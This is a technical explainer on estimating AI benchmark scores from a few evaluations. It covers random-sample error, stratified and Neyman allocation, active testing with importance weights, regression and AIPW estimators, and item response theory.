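# Estimating AI Capabilities and Risks from Few Evaluations

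## What is being estimated, and how accurate is a random sample of tasks?

An AI benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks or questions with a rule for scoring the answers. The main result is usually the model's average score over the whole collection. Calculating it exactly requires running the model on every task, which has become slow and expensive, so evaluators often run only some of the tasks and estimate the average from those. The simplest method is to pick tasks at random and report their average score. Researchers have proposed many more sophisticated estimators, most of which use earlier models' results on the same tasks. Whether these are worth using depends first on how accurate the simple average is.

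The *task pool* is the full collection of N *items*, each a single task or question. The *target model* is the model under evaluation, and it runs on a *subset* of n items. Often there are also *reference models*, earlier models whose scores on all N items are already available. Those scores form a *score matrix*, with one row per reference model and one column per item. If answers are simply right or wrong, each cell is a 1 or a 0. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, describe the problem as estimating the target's average score over all N items from its n scores, using the score matrix if it helps. Real score matrices are easy to obtain. For example, Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, built one from the public results of 129 AI agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues from 12 Python code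 repositories.

The obvious reason to stop at n tasks is money. *EarlyEval* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites public leaderboard data showing that a single pass over the 517 tasks of SWE-bench Multimodal cost $2,270 with Claude 5, a little over $4 a task. A team tuning an agent pays again after each change. PaperBench, in which an agent replicates twenty machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500 per evaluation, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). Question answering is no longer cheap either. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that benchmarks models, put the cost of running the exam-style benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on Claude Fable 5 at about $2,200. Outside safety testers are also short of time. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some now get days instead of weeks with a model before its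 release, often through a rate-limited connection shared with other testers.

So people run only a sample of the tasks. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (Li, Ming and colleagues, 2026) tests general-purpose agents on parts of seven benchmarks, including 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 124 of the 1,266 in BrowseComp, a web-search benchmark.

An evaluator first has to decide what to estimate, because different goals call for different data. The goal may be the average score on this particular pool of tasks, or the average over a wider set that the pool represents, such as fixing bugs in Python generally. A buyer choosing between two models only needs to know which is better. A safety tester may have little use for an average and instead want separate estimates for several abilities (a *capability profile*) or the rate of one particular failure. The average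 on the fixed pool is the easiest to analyse, and most estimators in the literature are designed for it.

### The error of a random sample

The target model would succeed on a share p of the N items. This assumes each item's score is fixed, although in practice a model may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. The evaluator draws n items without replacement, with every subset of n items equally likely, and reports the share the model passes, called the *random-sample mean*.

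Any single draw is a success with probability p, so its expected value is p and its variance is p(1 − p). The average of n draws therefore also has expected value p. If the draws were independent, the variance of the average would be p(1 − p)/n. They are not quite independent, because an item that has come up once cannot come up again, and so a success on one draw makes a success on the next slightly less likely. Write c for the covariance between two draws. The variance of the total number of successes is then

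n·p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)·c

and one special case is enough to find c. If n = N, the evaluator has drawn the entire pool, the total is Np every time, and the variance is zero. That forces c = −p(1 − p)/(N − 1). Putting this back in, dividing by n² and taking the square root gives the *standard error*, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth:

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n ) × √( (N − n)/(N − 1) )

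The second factor is the finite-pool correction. It shrinks the error by about 5 percent when the subset is a tenth of the pool and by 29 percent when it is half. The factor is zero when the subset is the whole pool. For graded scores, such as partial credit, the variance of the scores over the pool replaces p(1 − p).

For a pool of 1,000 items, a subset of 100 and a model that succeeds on 70 percent, the first factor is 4.58 points and the correction is 0.949, so the standard error is 4.35 points. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side, or ±8.5 points. This relies on a bell-curve approximation, which can mislead when n is small. The table repeats the calculation for other subset sizes. Its last column is the *mean absolute error* (MAE), the average size of the error regardless of direction, which is 0.8 times the standard error when errors follow a bell curve.

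| Items run, of 1,000 | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points) | MAE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.32 | ±12.4 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 4.35 | ±8.5 | 3.5 |
| 200 | 2.90 | ±5.7 | 2.3 |
| 500 | 1.45 | ±2.8 | 1.2 |
| 890 | 0.51 | ±1.0 | 0.4 |

As the bottom row shows, an evaluator who wants the score to within one point has to run about 890 of the 1,000 items, so leaving out the rest is hardly worthwhile. In a pool of 100,000, the same precision takes about 7,500 items, or only 7.5 percent. Accuracy depends mostly on the number of items run, not on their share of the pool, so knowing that an evaluator ran 10 percent of a benchmark tells us little about accuracy unless we also know the benchmark's size.

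Measured errors closely match the formula. Qiu repeatedly drew 40 random tasks from the 500 in SWE-bench Verified and found that the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 points. The formula gives 7.0 for an agent that solves 70 percent of the tasks and 7.6 for one that solves half. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, ran the same kind of check on 70 benchmarks. On the 44 text benchmarks, the average MAE of a random subset was 7.4 points with 2 percent of the items, 3.2 points with 10 percent and 1.05 points with half. Under the correction, errors at those three shares should be in the ratio 7 to 3 to 1 whatever the size of the pool, and the measured errors are very close to that ratio. Errors were larger on the ten agent benchmarks, at 5.5 points with 10 percent of the items, most likely because agent benchmarks tend to have fewer tasks, which makes a 10 percent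 sample very small.

Sampling error of this size is easy to overlook. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved 40.0 percent of their 50 SWE-bench tasks, with a spread of ±1.0 over three runs. That spread covers only the variation between runs on the same 50 tasks. The error from the choice of tasks is separate, and can amount to ±13 points for a score of 40 percent on 50 tasks drawn from 500.

All of this assumes that tasks are drawn individually at random. Picking them at random from a few convenient groups changes the error. When Qiu first picked two code repositories and then 20 tasks from each, the standard deviation rose from 7.1 to 9.0 points, so those 40 tasks gave about the same precision as 26 drawn individually. The estimate was also 3 to 4 points too low on average, because every eligible repository was equally likely to be picked, regardless of how many tasks it held. Precision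 falls much further when items are near-copies of each other. On GSM-Symbolic, which produces school mathematics problems by changing the details of a template, the standard deviation was 2.7 points for 100 problems from 100 templates and 9.2 points for 100 problems from ten templates.

### When the pool average is not the goal

*New Report* (2026), a summary of new guidance on benchmark statistics from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", the score on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", the score over the wider population of similar questions. The finite-pool correction does not apply to generalized accuracy, because the wider population is unlimited. Dropping the correction widens the interval in the worked example only from ±8.5 to ±9.0 points. The distinction matters more when the evaluator runs all 1,000 items, which gives the benchmark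 accuracy with no sampling error but still leaves an uncertainty of ±2.8 points in generalized accuracy. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark without differing significantly on the domain it represents, as NIST points out for the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. Even ±2.8 is optimistic if the pool is not a random sample of the domain, and it seldom is. Tasks drawn from twelve repositories, for example, cover only a small part of all Python code.

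When two models run on the same subset, an easy draw raises both scores, so part of the sampling error cancels when the models are ranked, though not in either model's average. Say one model succeeds on 70 percent of the 1,000 items and another on 75 percent, and their results differ on a fifth of the items. With 100 shared items, the standard error of the gap is 4.2 points; with a separate random subset for each model, it is 6.0. Sharing the subset requires no extra runs and is clearly right, but a five-point gap is still barely more than one standard error, which is too small to rank the models reliably.

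How little data a ranking needs depends on how far apart the models are and which items the evaluator uses. Hugging Face's survey of evaluation costs includes a case from HELM, a large 2022 suite of language-model tests, in which cutting computing 100- to 200-fold left the order of the models nearly unchanged. The largest cut it reports for agent benchmarks is 2- to 3.5-fold. In *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025) used only 20 questions to place a new model among six OpenAI models. They ran each of the six ten times on every question, then calculated the probability that the new model's ability lay between each neighbouring pair. The most likely position had a probability of at least 65 percent with 20 questions, but less than half with ten or fewer. The questions were hand-picked so that at least one and at most half of a group of early-2025 models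 could answer each. This is sensible for ranking, since a question that every model passes cannot separate them, but it makes the raw success rate useless as an estimate of a pool average, where easy questions count as much as hard ones.

Ability profiles and rare failure rates require the most items to estimate. If an evaluator spreads 100 items evenly over ten abilities, each ability gets ten items, and at a 70 percent success rate the standard error of each estimate is about 14 percentage points. If only one item in 1,000 triggers a dangerous behaviour, a random subset of 100 has a 90 percent chance of missing it.

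### Bias, variance and the trade between them

The random-sample mean has no *bias*, meaning that its error averages to zero over all the subsets the evaluator might have drawn. All its error comes from *variance*, the spread of the estimate across draws. Other estimators reduce variance by introducing some bias, so comparing them requires a measure that counts both. The mean squared error does this, since it equals the squared bias plus the variance. Its square root, the *root mean square error* (RMSE), is in points, like the score, and equals the standard error when the estimator is unbiased. MAE also counts both but gives less weight to occasional large misses.

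Suppose the reference models average 65 percent on the pool, and the evaluator reports the midpoint between that figure and the random-sample mean. For the 70 percent model and 100 items, this estimate is 2.5 points too low on average, but its spread is half that of the random-sample mean, at 2.2 points. Its RMSE is 3.3 points, compared with 4.35 for the random sample alone, so the estimate improves without running any more items. For a much stronger model that succeeds on 90 percent, the same method is 12.5 points too low on average and has an RMSE of 12.6, compared with 2.8 for the random sample alone. The method does worse here because the stronger model resembles the reference models less closely.

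Published error figures usually average over many target models as well as many draws, so they can hide a large error on one model. Zhang and colleagues report the "estimation gap", which is the MAE over all the target models. If a method misses by 2 points on nine ordinary models and by 12 on an eagerly awaited new one, its MAE is 3.0, which looks better than a random sample that misses by 3.5 on all ten.

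Testing many models on one subset doesn't average away the error from an unrepresentative draw either. Ling and colleagues show that models tend to fail on the same items, so an unrepresentative subset pushes most of their estimates in the same direction, and adding more models of the same kind doesn't remove the shift. In their data, most random subsets give good estimates, but a few give bad ones for nearly every model. A method that wins on a single subset may therefore have won by chance. Zhang and colleagues repeated each of their comparisons over 100 random trials for this sort of reason.

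### What randomness buys

The derivation of the standard error does not depend on any property of the items. The estimate is unbiased even if the items vary widely in difficulty, some are duplicates, and the target is unlike any earlier model. The evaluator can estimate the standard error from the sample by substituting the observed success rate for p. A more cautious evaluator can use p = 0.5, which maximizes p(1 − p) and raises the standard error in the example to only 4.7 points.

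There is also a guarantee that does without the bell curve. Serfling's inequality, which *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) applies to audits of a deployed model, covers any scores between 0 and 1 drawn without replacement. The probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by ε or more is at most

exp( −2nε² / (1 − (n − 1)/N) )

and the same bound holds in the other direction. With 100 items out of 1,000 it yields a 95 percent interval of ±12.9 points. That is half as wide again as ±8.5, but it holds for any pool and any model.

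If somebody instead chooses the 100 items by hand, the target might succeed on 70 of them. Without any assumption about how the other 900 relate to those 100, the pool average could be anything from 7 percent, if the target fails all the rest, to 97 percent, if it passes them all. Random selection makes such extremes very unlikely. With a hand-picked subset, the quality of the estimate depends on how good the reason is for believing that the unseen items behave like the seen ones.

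For a random sample of tasks, the sample mean is the only estimate based solely on the number of successes that is unbiased for every possible pool. If the model can solve nothing in the pool, the count is always 0, so the estimate for a count of 0 must be 0. If the model can solve exactly one item, the count is 0 or 1, and because the estimate for 0 is already fixed, the requirement of no bias fixes the estimate for 1. Repeating the argument for two solvable items, then three, and so on fixes the estimate for every count, and each estimate equals the sample mean.

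An estimator that beats the sample average must therefore have some bias, as the midpoint recipe did, or take into account which items the model solved, not just how many. Either way, it needs information from outside the sample. Suppose that, in the score matrix, the reference models scored four points higher on the chosen 100 items than on the whole pool. The chosen items are then probably easier than the pool, and it would be reasonable to revise the target's 70 percent downwards. The size of the revision depends on whether the same items are easy for the target as for the reference models, and the target's 100 scores offer only a limited check on that.

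## How can earlier models' results or unequal sampling improve a random sample?

An evaluator can use outside information at two points and still select items at random. Before the draw, the evaluator can use it to give some items a higher chance of selection, as long as the estimate corrects for the unequal chances. After the draw, the evaluator can use it to help predict the target model's scores on the items left out.

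### Stratified sampling and Neyman allocation

The simplest way to steer a random draw is to divide the pool into groups, or *strata*, and take a separate random sample from each. If stratum h holds a share W_h of the pool, the estimate is

Σ W_h × (average score of the sampled items in stratum h)

The stratified estimate is unbiased however the evaluator forms the strata, because each sample average is unbiased for its own stratum. Good strata reduce the variance because the evaluator fixes the number of items from each group in advance, whereas an ordinary random sample may happen to contain too many easy items.

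Suppose the evaluator sorts the earlier pool of 1,000 items by how many reference models solve each one. The target model still succeeds on 70 percent overall, but its success rate differs between the strata:

| Stratum | Items in pool | Target's success rate | Proportional draws | Neyman draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 94% | 50 | 34 |
| Medium | 300 | 60% | 30 | 42 |
| Hard | 200 | 25% | 20 | 24 |
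| Standard error (points) | | | 3.53 | 3.33 |

*Proportional allocation* samples each stratum in proportion to its size. Only variation within strata then contributes to the error, so the standard error falls from 4.35 points to 3.53.

*Neyman allocation*, which the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, takes more draws from strata where scores vary more. Ignoring the finite-pool correction, stratum h adds W_h²σ_h²/n_h to the variance of the estimate, where W_h is the stratum's share of the pool, σ_h is the standard deviation of its scores, and n_h is its number of draws. One extra draw from the stratum lowers the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/n_h². At the best allocation, this reduction is the same in every stratum, because otherwise moving a draw to a stratum with a larger reduction would lower the total variance. The number of draws n_h must therefore be proportional to W_h·σ_h.

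In the example, this gains only another 0.2 points. The standard deviation of right-or-wrong scores is 0.5 when the success rate is 50 percent and still 0.4 when it is 20 or 80 percent. Only strata that the target nearly always passes or nearly always fails should get far fewer draws than a share proportional to their size.

Neyman's rule also depends on spreads that nobody knows before running the target. *TS-Neyman* (2026) treats this as a sequential problem, in which the evaluator learns the spreads from the same samples used for the estimate. Proportional allocation doesn't require knowing the spreads. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that it is the best choice under a different criterion, a worst-case guarantee from Hoeffding's inequality, which is closely related to Serfling's. Proportional allocation is therefore a sensible default when the evaluator has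 only a vague idea of the spreads.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, guess the spreads with a *surrogate model*, a smaller and cheaper model that stands in for the target. The surrogate answers every question in the pool ten times. Questions on which all ten answers agree form one stratum, and the rest go into four equal-sized strata according to how much the answers disagree. For each stratum, the researchers treat the average share of answers that match the surrogate's most common answer to each question as a success rate p_h, and estimate σ_h as √(p_h(1 − p_h)). They then add 0.75 to this estimate before allocating the draws. Since the square root never exceeds 0.5, a question in the least certain stratum is at most 1.67 times as likely to be selected as one in the most certain, which keeps the allocation fairly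 close to proportional.

On four benchmarks, with targets that included GPT-5.4, the method lowered the mean squared error by up to 28 percent with 70 items, which is a 15 percent cut in RMSE. It needed 144 items to match the precision of 200 random items on MMLU-Redux, a test of academic knowledge, and on average it needed 22.9 percent fewer items across the four benchmarks. Liu and colleagues also measured how much stratification and allocation each contributed on MMLU-Redux. Strata with proportional allocation reduced the squared error to 91.4 percent of the random sample's, and surrogate-guided allocation reduced it to 83.7 percent. Using the target's true spreads reduced it to 82.8 percent, so better guesses of the spreads would hardly have helped. These figures are somewhat noisy, since the guessed spreads did better than the true ones at 100 items.

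For the 3,000 questions in MMLU-Redux, the method generates 30,000 surrogate answers to avoid grading 56 answers from the target. This makes sense if experts grade the answers by hand, but much less if the main expense is running the models. A score matrix provides difficulty strata without these extra answers. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026), which covers human grading, likewise recommends starting with a simple sample organised by existing scores, and adding more complex methods only if they improve the result after counting the full cost of the evaluation.

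### Active testing and importance weights

Active testing applies unequal sampling to individual items. Each item has its own probability of selection, which the evaluator can revise after every result. The estimate multiplies item i's score s_i by an *importance weight* of 1/(N·q_i), where N is the number of items in the pool and q_i is the item's probability of selection. An item with twice the chance it would have in an equal draw counts half as much. On average, the item contributes q_i × s_i/(N·q_i) = s_i/N, which is its share of the pool average. The probabilities cancel, so the estimate is unbiased for any choice of them, as long as no item's probability is zero.

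Work on active testing usually measures *loss*, a score for which higher is worse, such as 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. Ideally, each item's probability of being drawn would be proportional to its loss. Every weighted loss would then equal the pool average, so a single draw would give the exact answer. In practice, the evaluator has to predict the losses, usually with a surrogate model.

The simple weight 1/(N·q_i) applies when each item goes back into the pool after its draw. Running the same item again is usually a waste, and the *levelled unbiased risk estimator* (LURE) adapts the weights to draws without replacement. Researchers first devised it for choosing training data and later brought it to evaluation, according to Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues, in *Active Surrogate Estimators*. The item drawn at step m gets the weight

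v_m = 1 + (N − n)/(N − m) × ( 1/((N − m + 1)·q_m) − 1 )

where q_m is the probability that the item had at that step. N − m + 1 items remain at step m, so if all have equal chances, the bracket is zero and the weight is 1. For an item with twice the equal chance, the bracket is −½. With 100 draws from 1,000 items, the factor in front rises from 0.90 at the first draw to 1 at the last, so this item's weight would be 0.55 at the start and 0.50 at the end. An early draw needs less correction because an item passed over at that point may still come up later. The final estimate is the average of the weighted losses.

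Early versions of active testing took too much compute to use on language models. They retrained the surrogate as results came in, and they ran the target on the entire pool to decide which items to label, which saves little if running the target takes most of the compute. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) made three changes in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*. They built the surrogate by putting a few labelled examples into a language model's prompt, and then left it fixed. They used a surrogate smaller than the target, for example a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to test the 70-billion version. They also showed that the surrogate's predictions could replace the target's when choosing items, so the target had to run only on the chosen ones.

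Across four text-classification datasets and budgets of up to 400 labels, this lowered the estimation error by a median of 32 percent compared with random sampling. Reductions were typically 25 to 50 percent and reached as high as 80 percent. Berrada and colleagues measure squared error, so the median reduction is about 18 percent in the units of the loss. They also tested shrinking an existing benchmark, where the correct answers are already available and only the target's runs cost money. In that setting, active testing beat random sampling on three of the four datasets and roughly matched it on the fourth.

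### How one large weight can ruin an estimate

The weights that remove the bias can also greatly increase the variance. Suppose the target fails 300 of 1,000 items. The surrogate predicts success on 500 items, and the evaluator gives each of these "safe" items one-twentieth the chance of being drawn that each of the other items has. If items are drawn with replacement, a safe item has a weight of 10.5 and any other item a weight of 0.525. If the surrogate is right and all 300 failures are among the other items, the failure rate estimated from 100 draws has a standard error of 2.6 percentage points, compared with 4.6 when every item has an equal chance.

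Suppose instead that the target fails 50 of the safe items, so the surrogate was wrong about one in ten of them, and 250 of the others. Each sampled failure on a safe item adds 10.5 points to the estimated failure rate. In 62 percent of samples there are no such failures, and the estimate averages 25 percent, though the true rate is 30 percent. In another 30 percent of samples there is exactly one, and the estimate jumps to about 35 percent. The estimator is still unbiased, but its standard error is now 7.5 points. The surrogate's errors on the safe items have reduced the precision of the 100 draws to that of about 37 ordinary ones.

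Berrada and colleagues encountered this problem on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Active testing with the 70-billion-parameter surrogate did poorly on one version of the 70-billion-parameter target, although the 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well. Wrong labels were the cause. Of the 45 sentences on which the target had the highest loss, 75 percent were mislabelled. A strong surrogate gives such a sentence little chance of selection because it predicts that the target will classify it correctly. If the sentence is selected anyway, the wrong label produces a very large loss, and the low selection probability gives that loss a large weight. Removing the high-loss sentences from the pool solved the problem.

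Mismatches between surrogate and target can be common even with correct labels. Liu and colleagues tried LURE on tasks where models write out their answers, using two different measures of the surrogate's uncertainty, and neither version beat random sampling on any of the four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights, so they switched to strata. Updating the surrogate during sampling does not fully solve the problem. Kossen and colleagues point out that early draws rely on a surrogate that has learned little, and the poorly chosen weights from those draws remain in the final estimate.

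One remedy is to cap the weights. *Importance Sampling is All You Need* (Shi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) does this when reweighting results from one coding benchmark to predict the score on another. Capping limits how much any single item can distort the estimate but brings back some bias. Mixing in a little equal-chance sampling also limits the weights, without adding bias. If the evaluator picks 5 percent of draws with equal chances, no weight in the simple scheme can exceed 20. Kossen and colleagues drop the weights altogether and average the surrogate's predicted losses over the entire pool. The surrogate's errors then directly affect the estimate, and Berrada and colleagues found that this method generally did worse than LURE when the surrogate was fixed and needed little compute.

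### Regression from the subset to the full score

The other family of methods leaves the draw alone and uses the score matrix afterwards. Zhang and colleagues call the most direct version *Random-Sampling-Learn*. The evaluator draws a random subset and looks up how each reference model scored on those n items and on the full pool. A regression then finds an intercept w₀ and one coefficient w_j per item that turn subset scores into full scores:

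estimated full score = w₀ + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n·s_n

The evaluator fits the coefficients by *ridge regression*, which minimises the squared prediction errors over the reference models plus a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The penalty keeps the coefficients small so that the formula does not fit chance patterns in the data. The evaluator then puts the target's n scores into the formula.

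The midpoint recipe from the discussion of bias is a crude formula of this kind. With 100 items and reference models that average 65 percent, its intercept is 32.5 points and each solved item adds half a point. Ridge regression can do better because it fits the formula to the subset drawn. If that subset is easy by chance, the reference models also score too high on it, and the fitted formula adjusts for that. It can also give more weight to items whose results closely track the full score.

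The variance is low because the formula removes much of the variation caused by which items happen to be drawn. But the estimate can be biased, because the formula relies on how subset scores relate to full scores among the reference models, without any test of whether the same relationship holds for the target. In Zhang and colleagues' tests with 50 items, the method cut the average error by 37 percent when the targets resembled the reference models, but roughly tripled it when the targets were stronger than the reference models.

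### Predicting each item, then correcting the predictions

*Augmented inverse propensity weighting* (AIPW), a method from the statistics of missing data, also uses the score matrix but does check its predictions against the target. It predicts the target's score on every single item, using the reference models' scores on that item. The evaluator fits this prediction rule on the n sampled items, for which the target's real scores are available, and applies it to the entire pool. The estimate is

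(average prediction over all N items) + (average of actual minus predicted score over the n sampled items)

If the predictions are three points too high on the random sample, they are probably about three points too high everywhere, and the second term subtracts the excess. Statisticians call this approach *prediction-powered inference*, and the predictions can come from any source. Commonly, an AI judge scores all the answers, and people rate a small sample of them to correct the judge's scores.

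AIPW can also be used to calculate how far to revise the 70 percent in the earlier example, where the reference models scored four points higher on the 100 chosen items than on the whole pool. Suppose a simple rule predicts the target's score on an item from the share of reference models that solve it, with a slope b fitted to the target's 100 scores. The AIPW estimate is then 70 − 4b. It is 66 percent if the target's success rate rises point for point with the reference models' (b = 1), and stays near 70 if the target's successes are unrelated to theirs (b close to zero).

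The gain in precision depends on how closely the predictions match the actual scores. For a fixed prediction rule, the average prediction over the pool is the same whichever items the evaluator draws, so all the sampling error comes from the second term, which is the mean prediction error in a random sample. If the predictions are correctly scaled and have a correlation of ρ with the actual scores, the variance of the errors is 1 − ρ² times the variance of the scores. The table applies this to a sample of 100 items from a very large pool and a model that succeeds on 70 percent of items.

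| Correlation ρ | Variance left | Standard error (points) | Random items needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.58 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 3.97 | 133 |
| 0.7 | 51% | 3.27 | 196 |
| 0.9 | 19% | 2.00 | 526 |

A correlation of 0.7 thus improves precision about as much as doubling the sample, and a correlation of 0.9 about as much as making it five times as large. According to Zhang and colleagues, AIPW can remove a share of the variance up to ρ²/(1 + n/N), which is close to ρ² when the subset is a small part of the pool.

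High correlations are hard to reach with right-or-wrong scores. A rule that labels each item a pass or a fail for this model, and is equally reliable for both labels, has to be right on about 88 percent of items for a correlation of 0.7 and on 96 percent for 0.9. Difficulty alone gives a lower correlation. In the stratified example, using the success rates of the three strata as predictions gives a correlation of 0.59 and would remove about a third of the variance, as proportional allocation did. Zhang and colleagues measured a 30 percent cut in average error for AIPW among similar models with 50 items, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7.

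### Overfitting, and predictions that use only past answers

These calculations assume a prediction rule that doesn't depend on the sample. In practice, the evaluator uses the same n items to fit the rule and to correct its predictions, which is a problem when reference models outnumber sampled items. AIPW's regression has one data point per sampled item and one coefficient per reference model. Zhang and colleagues had 50 items and, depending on the benchmark, between about 60 and 336 reference models. With more coefficients than data points, a regression without a penalty can usually reproduce all 50 scores exactly, even if the reference models' results are pure noise. The prediction errors on the sample are then all zero, so the correction is zero too. The estimate is just the average of the predictions, which may be badly wrong on the unseen items.

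The ridge penalty prevents a perfect fit, but errors on the sample still tend to be smaller than errors on the rest of the pool, so the relevant correlation in the table is the one for items not used in the fitting. A standard solution is to split the sample, fit the rule on one half, use the other half for the correction, then swap the halves and average the results. This leaves even fewer items for fitting each rule, which matters when the sample has only 50.

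Wu, Nair and Candès (2026), in *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, avoid the problem by working through the items one at a time, and they combine prediction with unequal sampling. From the score matrix, which may have gaps, their method first works out a short list of numbers for each reference model and each item. Roughly, a model's list describes its abilities and an item's list describes the abilities it calls for. The better the two match, the higher the predicted chance of success. A new target starts with the average list of the reference models, and the method updates this after each answer. At every step it calculates

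(average prediction over all N items) + (actual − predicted score on the drawn item)/(N·q)

where q is the drawn item's probability. The final estimate is the average over all steps. Each prediction uses only earlier answers, so no item helps to fit the prediction that it corrects, and the estimate is exactly unbiased even if the model of abilities is wrong.

For a correction of this form, the best sampling probabilities are proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the target's true chance of success on the item. This is Neyman's rule applied to single items, and it favours those with p near one half. Wu and colleagues use their predicted chances in place of p, and also favour items that help estimate the new model's abilities quickly. By default, their method spreads 5 percent of the sampling probability equally over the pool. Because the importance weight multiplies a prediction error instead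 of a full score, a large weight does little harm when the prediction is good, but a confident wrong prediction can still move the estimate a long way. In their tests, the method needed as few as a fifth of the items to match the interval width of equal-chance sampling.

### Choosing items to suit the regression

AIPW needs random selection because the random sample makes its correction trustworthy. Regression from the subset to the full score lacks this protection even with a random sample, so the evaluator can instead choose the items that are most useful for the regression. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026) do this with *minimum redundancy maximum relevance* (mRMR) in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*.

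The method rests on *mutual information*, a measure of how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero if the two are unrelated. An item is relevant if the reference models' results on it have high mutual information with their full scores. It is redundant if its results have high mutual information with those of items already in the subset. Finding the best subset of all is computationally infeasible, so the selection proceeds one item at a time:

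1. Calculate the relevance of every item in the pool, and start the subset with the most relevant one.
2. For every remaining item, calculate its average mutual information with the items chosen so far.
3. Divide the item's relevance by this average, and add the item with the highest ratio to the subset.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset has n items.

Suppose the method chooses item A first. Item B is nearly a copy of A, with a relevance of 0.6 and mutual information of 0.9 with A. Item C has a relevance of 0.3 and mutual information of 0.2 with A. The ratio of relevance to mutual information is 0.67 for B and 1.5 for C, so the method chooses C next. Items that every reference model solves, or that none does, have no relevance. The method mostly selects items of medium difficulty, so the regression is needed to estimate the pool average from the results.

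For the regression, Bowyer and colleagues use *kernel ridge regression*, which predicts the target's full score from its similarity to each reference model. With right-or-wrong scores, the similarity between two models is

K = (1 + number of subset items that both models solve)²

Squaring lets the method account for pairs of items. Solving two items together may be more or less informative about a model than the two results are separately, and an ordinary regression with one coefficient per item cannot capture this. The method finds one coefficient α_i for each reference model by solving (K + λI)α = y, where K is now the table of similarities between all reference models, I is the identity matrix and y is the list of their full scores. The target's estimated score is the sum of its similarities to the reference models, each multiplied by that model's α_i. To set the penalty λ, the method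 leaves out one reference model at a time, predicts its full score from the others, and keeps the λ that gives the smallest errors.

Like AIPW, this regression can overfit, but under the opposite condition. Its data points are the reference models, so it has too little data when the subset has more items than there are reference models. Bowyer and colleagues found that the regression's advantage over older methods shrank as the number of items grew relative to the number of reference models. The selection step also needs enough reference models, because with only 15, some of the often thousands of candidate items can look relevant by chance. On right-or-wrong benchmarks, the full method had the lowest errors with 30 or more reference models. With graded scores, such as ratings of summaries, its subsets were not consistently better than the best of 10,000 random ones, and the regression worked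 better without the square.

The predictions also tend to be too high for the weakest models and too low for the strongest. If a target model passes every item in the subset, the regression has no information about how far that model is ahead of the reference models. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than those in the score matrix.

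## How does item response theory estimate ability from a few questions?

*Item response theory* (IRT) describes each item once, with a curve that gives the chance of success at every level of ability. An evaluator can then estimate a model's ability from whichever items it ran, and compare models on a common scale even if each ran different items. Regression requires a new formula for every subset of items and provides no such scale. Educational testers developed IRT for human exams. Researchers now apply it widely to AI benchmarks, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) extends it to safety tests.

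### Ability, difficulty and discrimination

The *one-parameter logistic model* (1PL) puts models and items on the same scale. Each model has an ability θ and each item has a difficulty b. The chance of success depends on the gap between them:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

When ability equals difficulty, p is 50 percent. The *discrimination* a determines how steeply the chance of success rises with ability. In the 1PL, all items share one value of a, while the *two-parameter logistic model* (2PL) gives each item its own. A model whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty has an 82 percent chance of success if a is 1.5, but only 62 percent if a is 0.5. A three-parameter version (3PL) adds a minimum chance of success for each item, because even a very weak model will get some multiple-choice questions right by guessing.

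Ability has no natural unit. Adding the same number to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the evaluator has to fix the scale by convention. Evaluators often set the reference models' average ability to 0 and its standard deviation to 1.

### Calibrating the items, then fitting the target

The first of two stages is *calibration*, in which the evaluator uses the score matrix to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of every item. The reference models' abilities are also unknown, so a typical procedure alternates between two steps. It holds the item estimates fixed and finds the abilities that make the observed scores most probable, then holds those abilities fixed and finds the item difficulties and discriminations that make the scores most probable. It repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

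In the second stage, the target runs on n items, whose curves now stay fixed, and the evaluator looks for the ability that makes its answers most probable. In the 2PL, that ability solves

Σ a_j·s_j = Σ a_j·p_j(θ)

where s_j is the target's score on item j, p_j(θ) is its predicted chance of success, and both sums run over the n items. The left side is the number of successes with each item weighted by its discrimination, and the right side is the total that a model of ability θ would get on average. Because the right side always rises with θ, there is only one solution. A target that passes every item would have infinite ability, so most methods also assume a bell curve of plausible abilities, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the middle.

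The second stage estimates a single number from n answers, so a few items can be enough if the curves from the first stage also hold for the target.

### How much one answer reveals

Suppose the target's ability rises by a small amount δ. The slope of the curve is a·p(1 − p), so the chance of success rises by a·p(1 − p)·δ. Dividing the slope by √(p(1 − p)), the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong score, and squaring the result gives the item's *information*:

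I = (a·p(1 − p))² / (p(1 − p)) = a²p(1 − p)

If the answers are independent once ability is fixed, the information I from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(ΣI).

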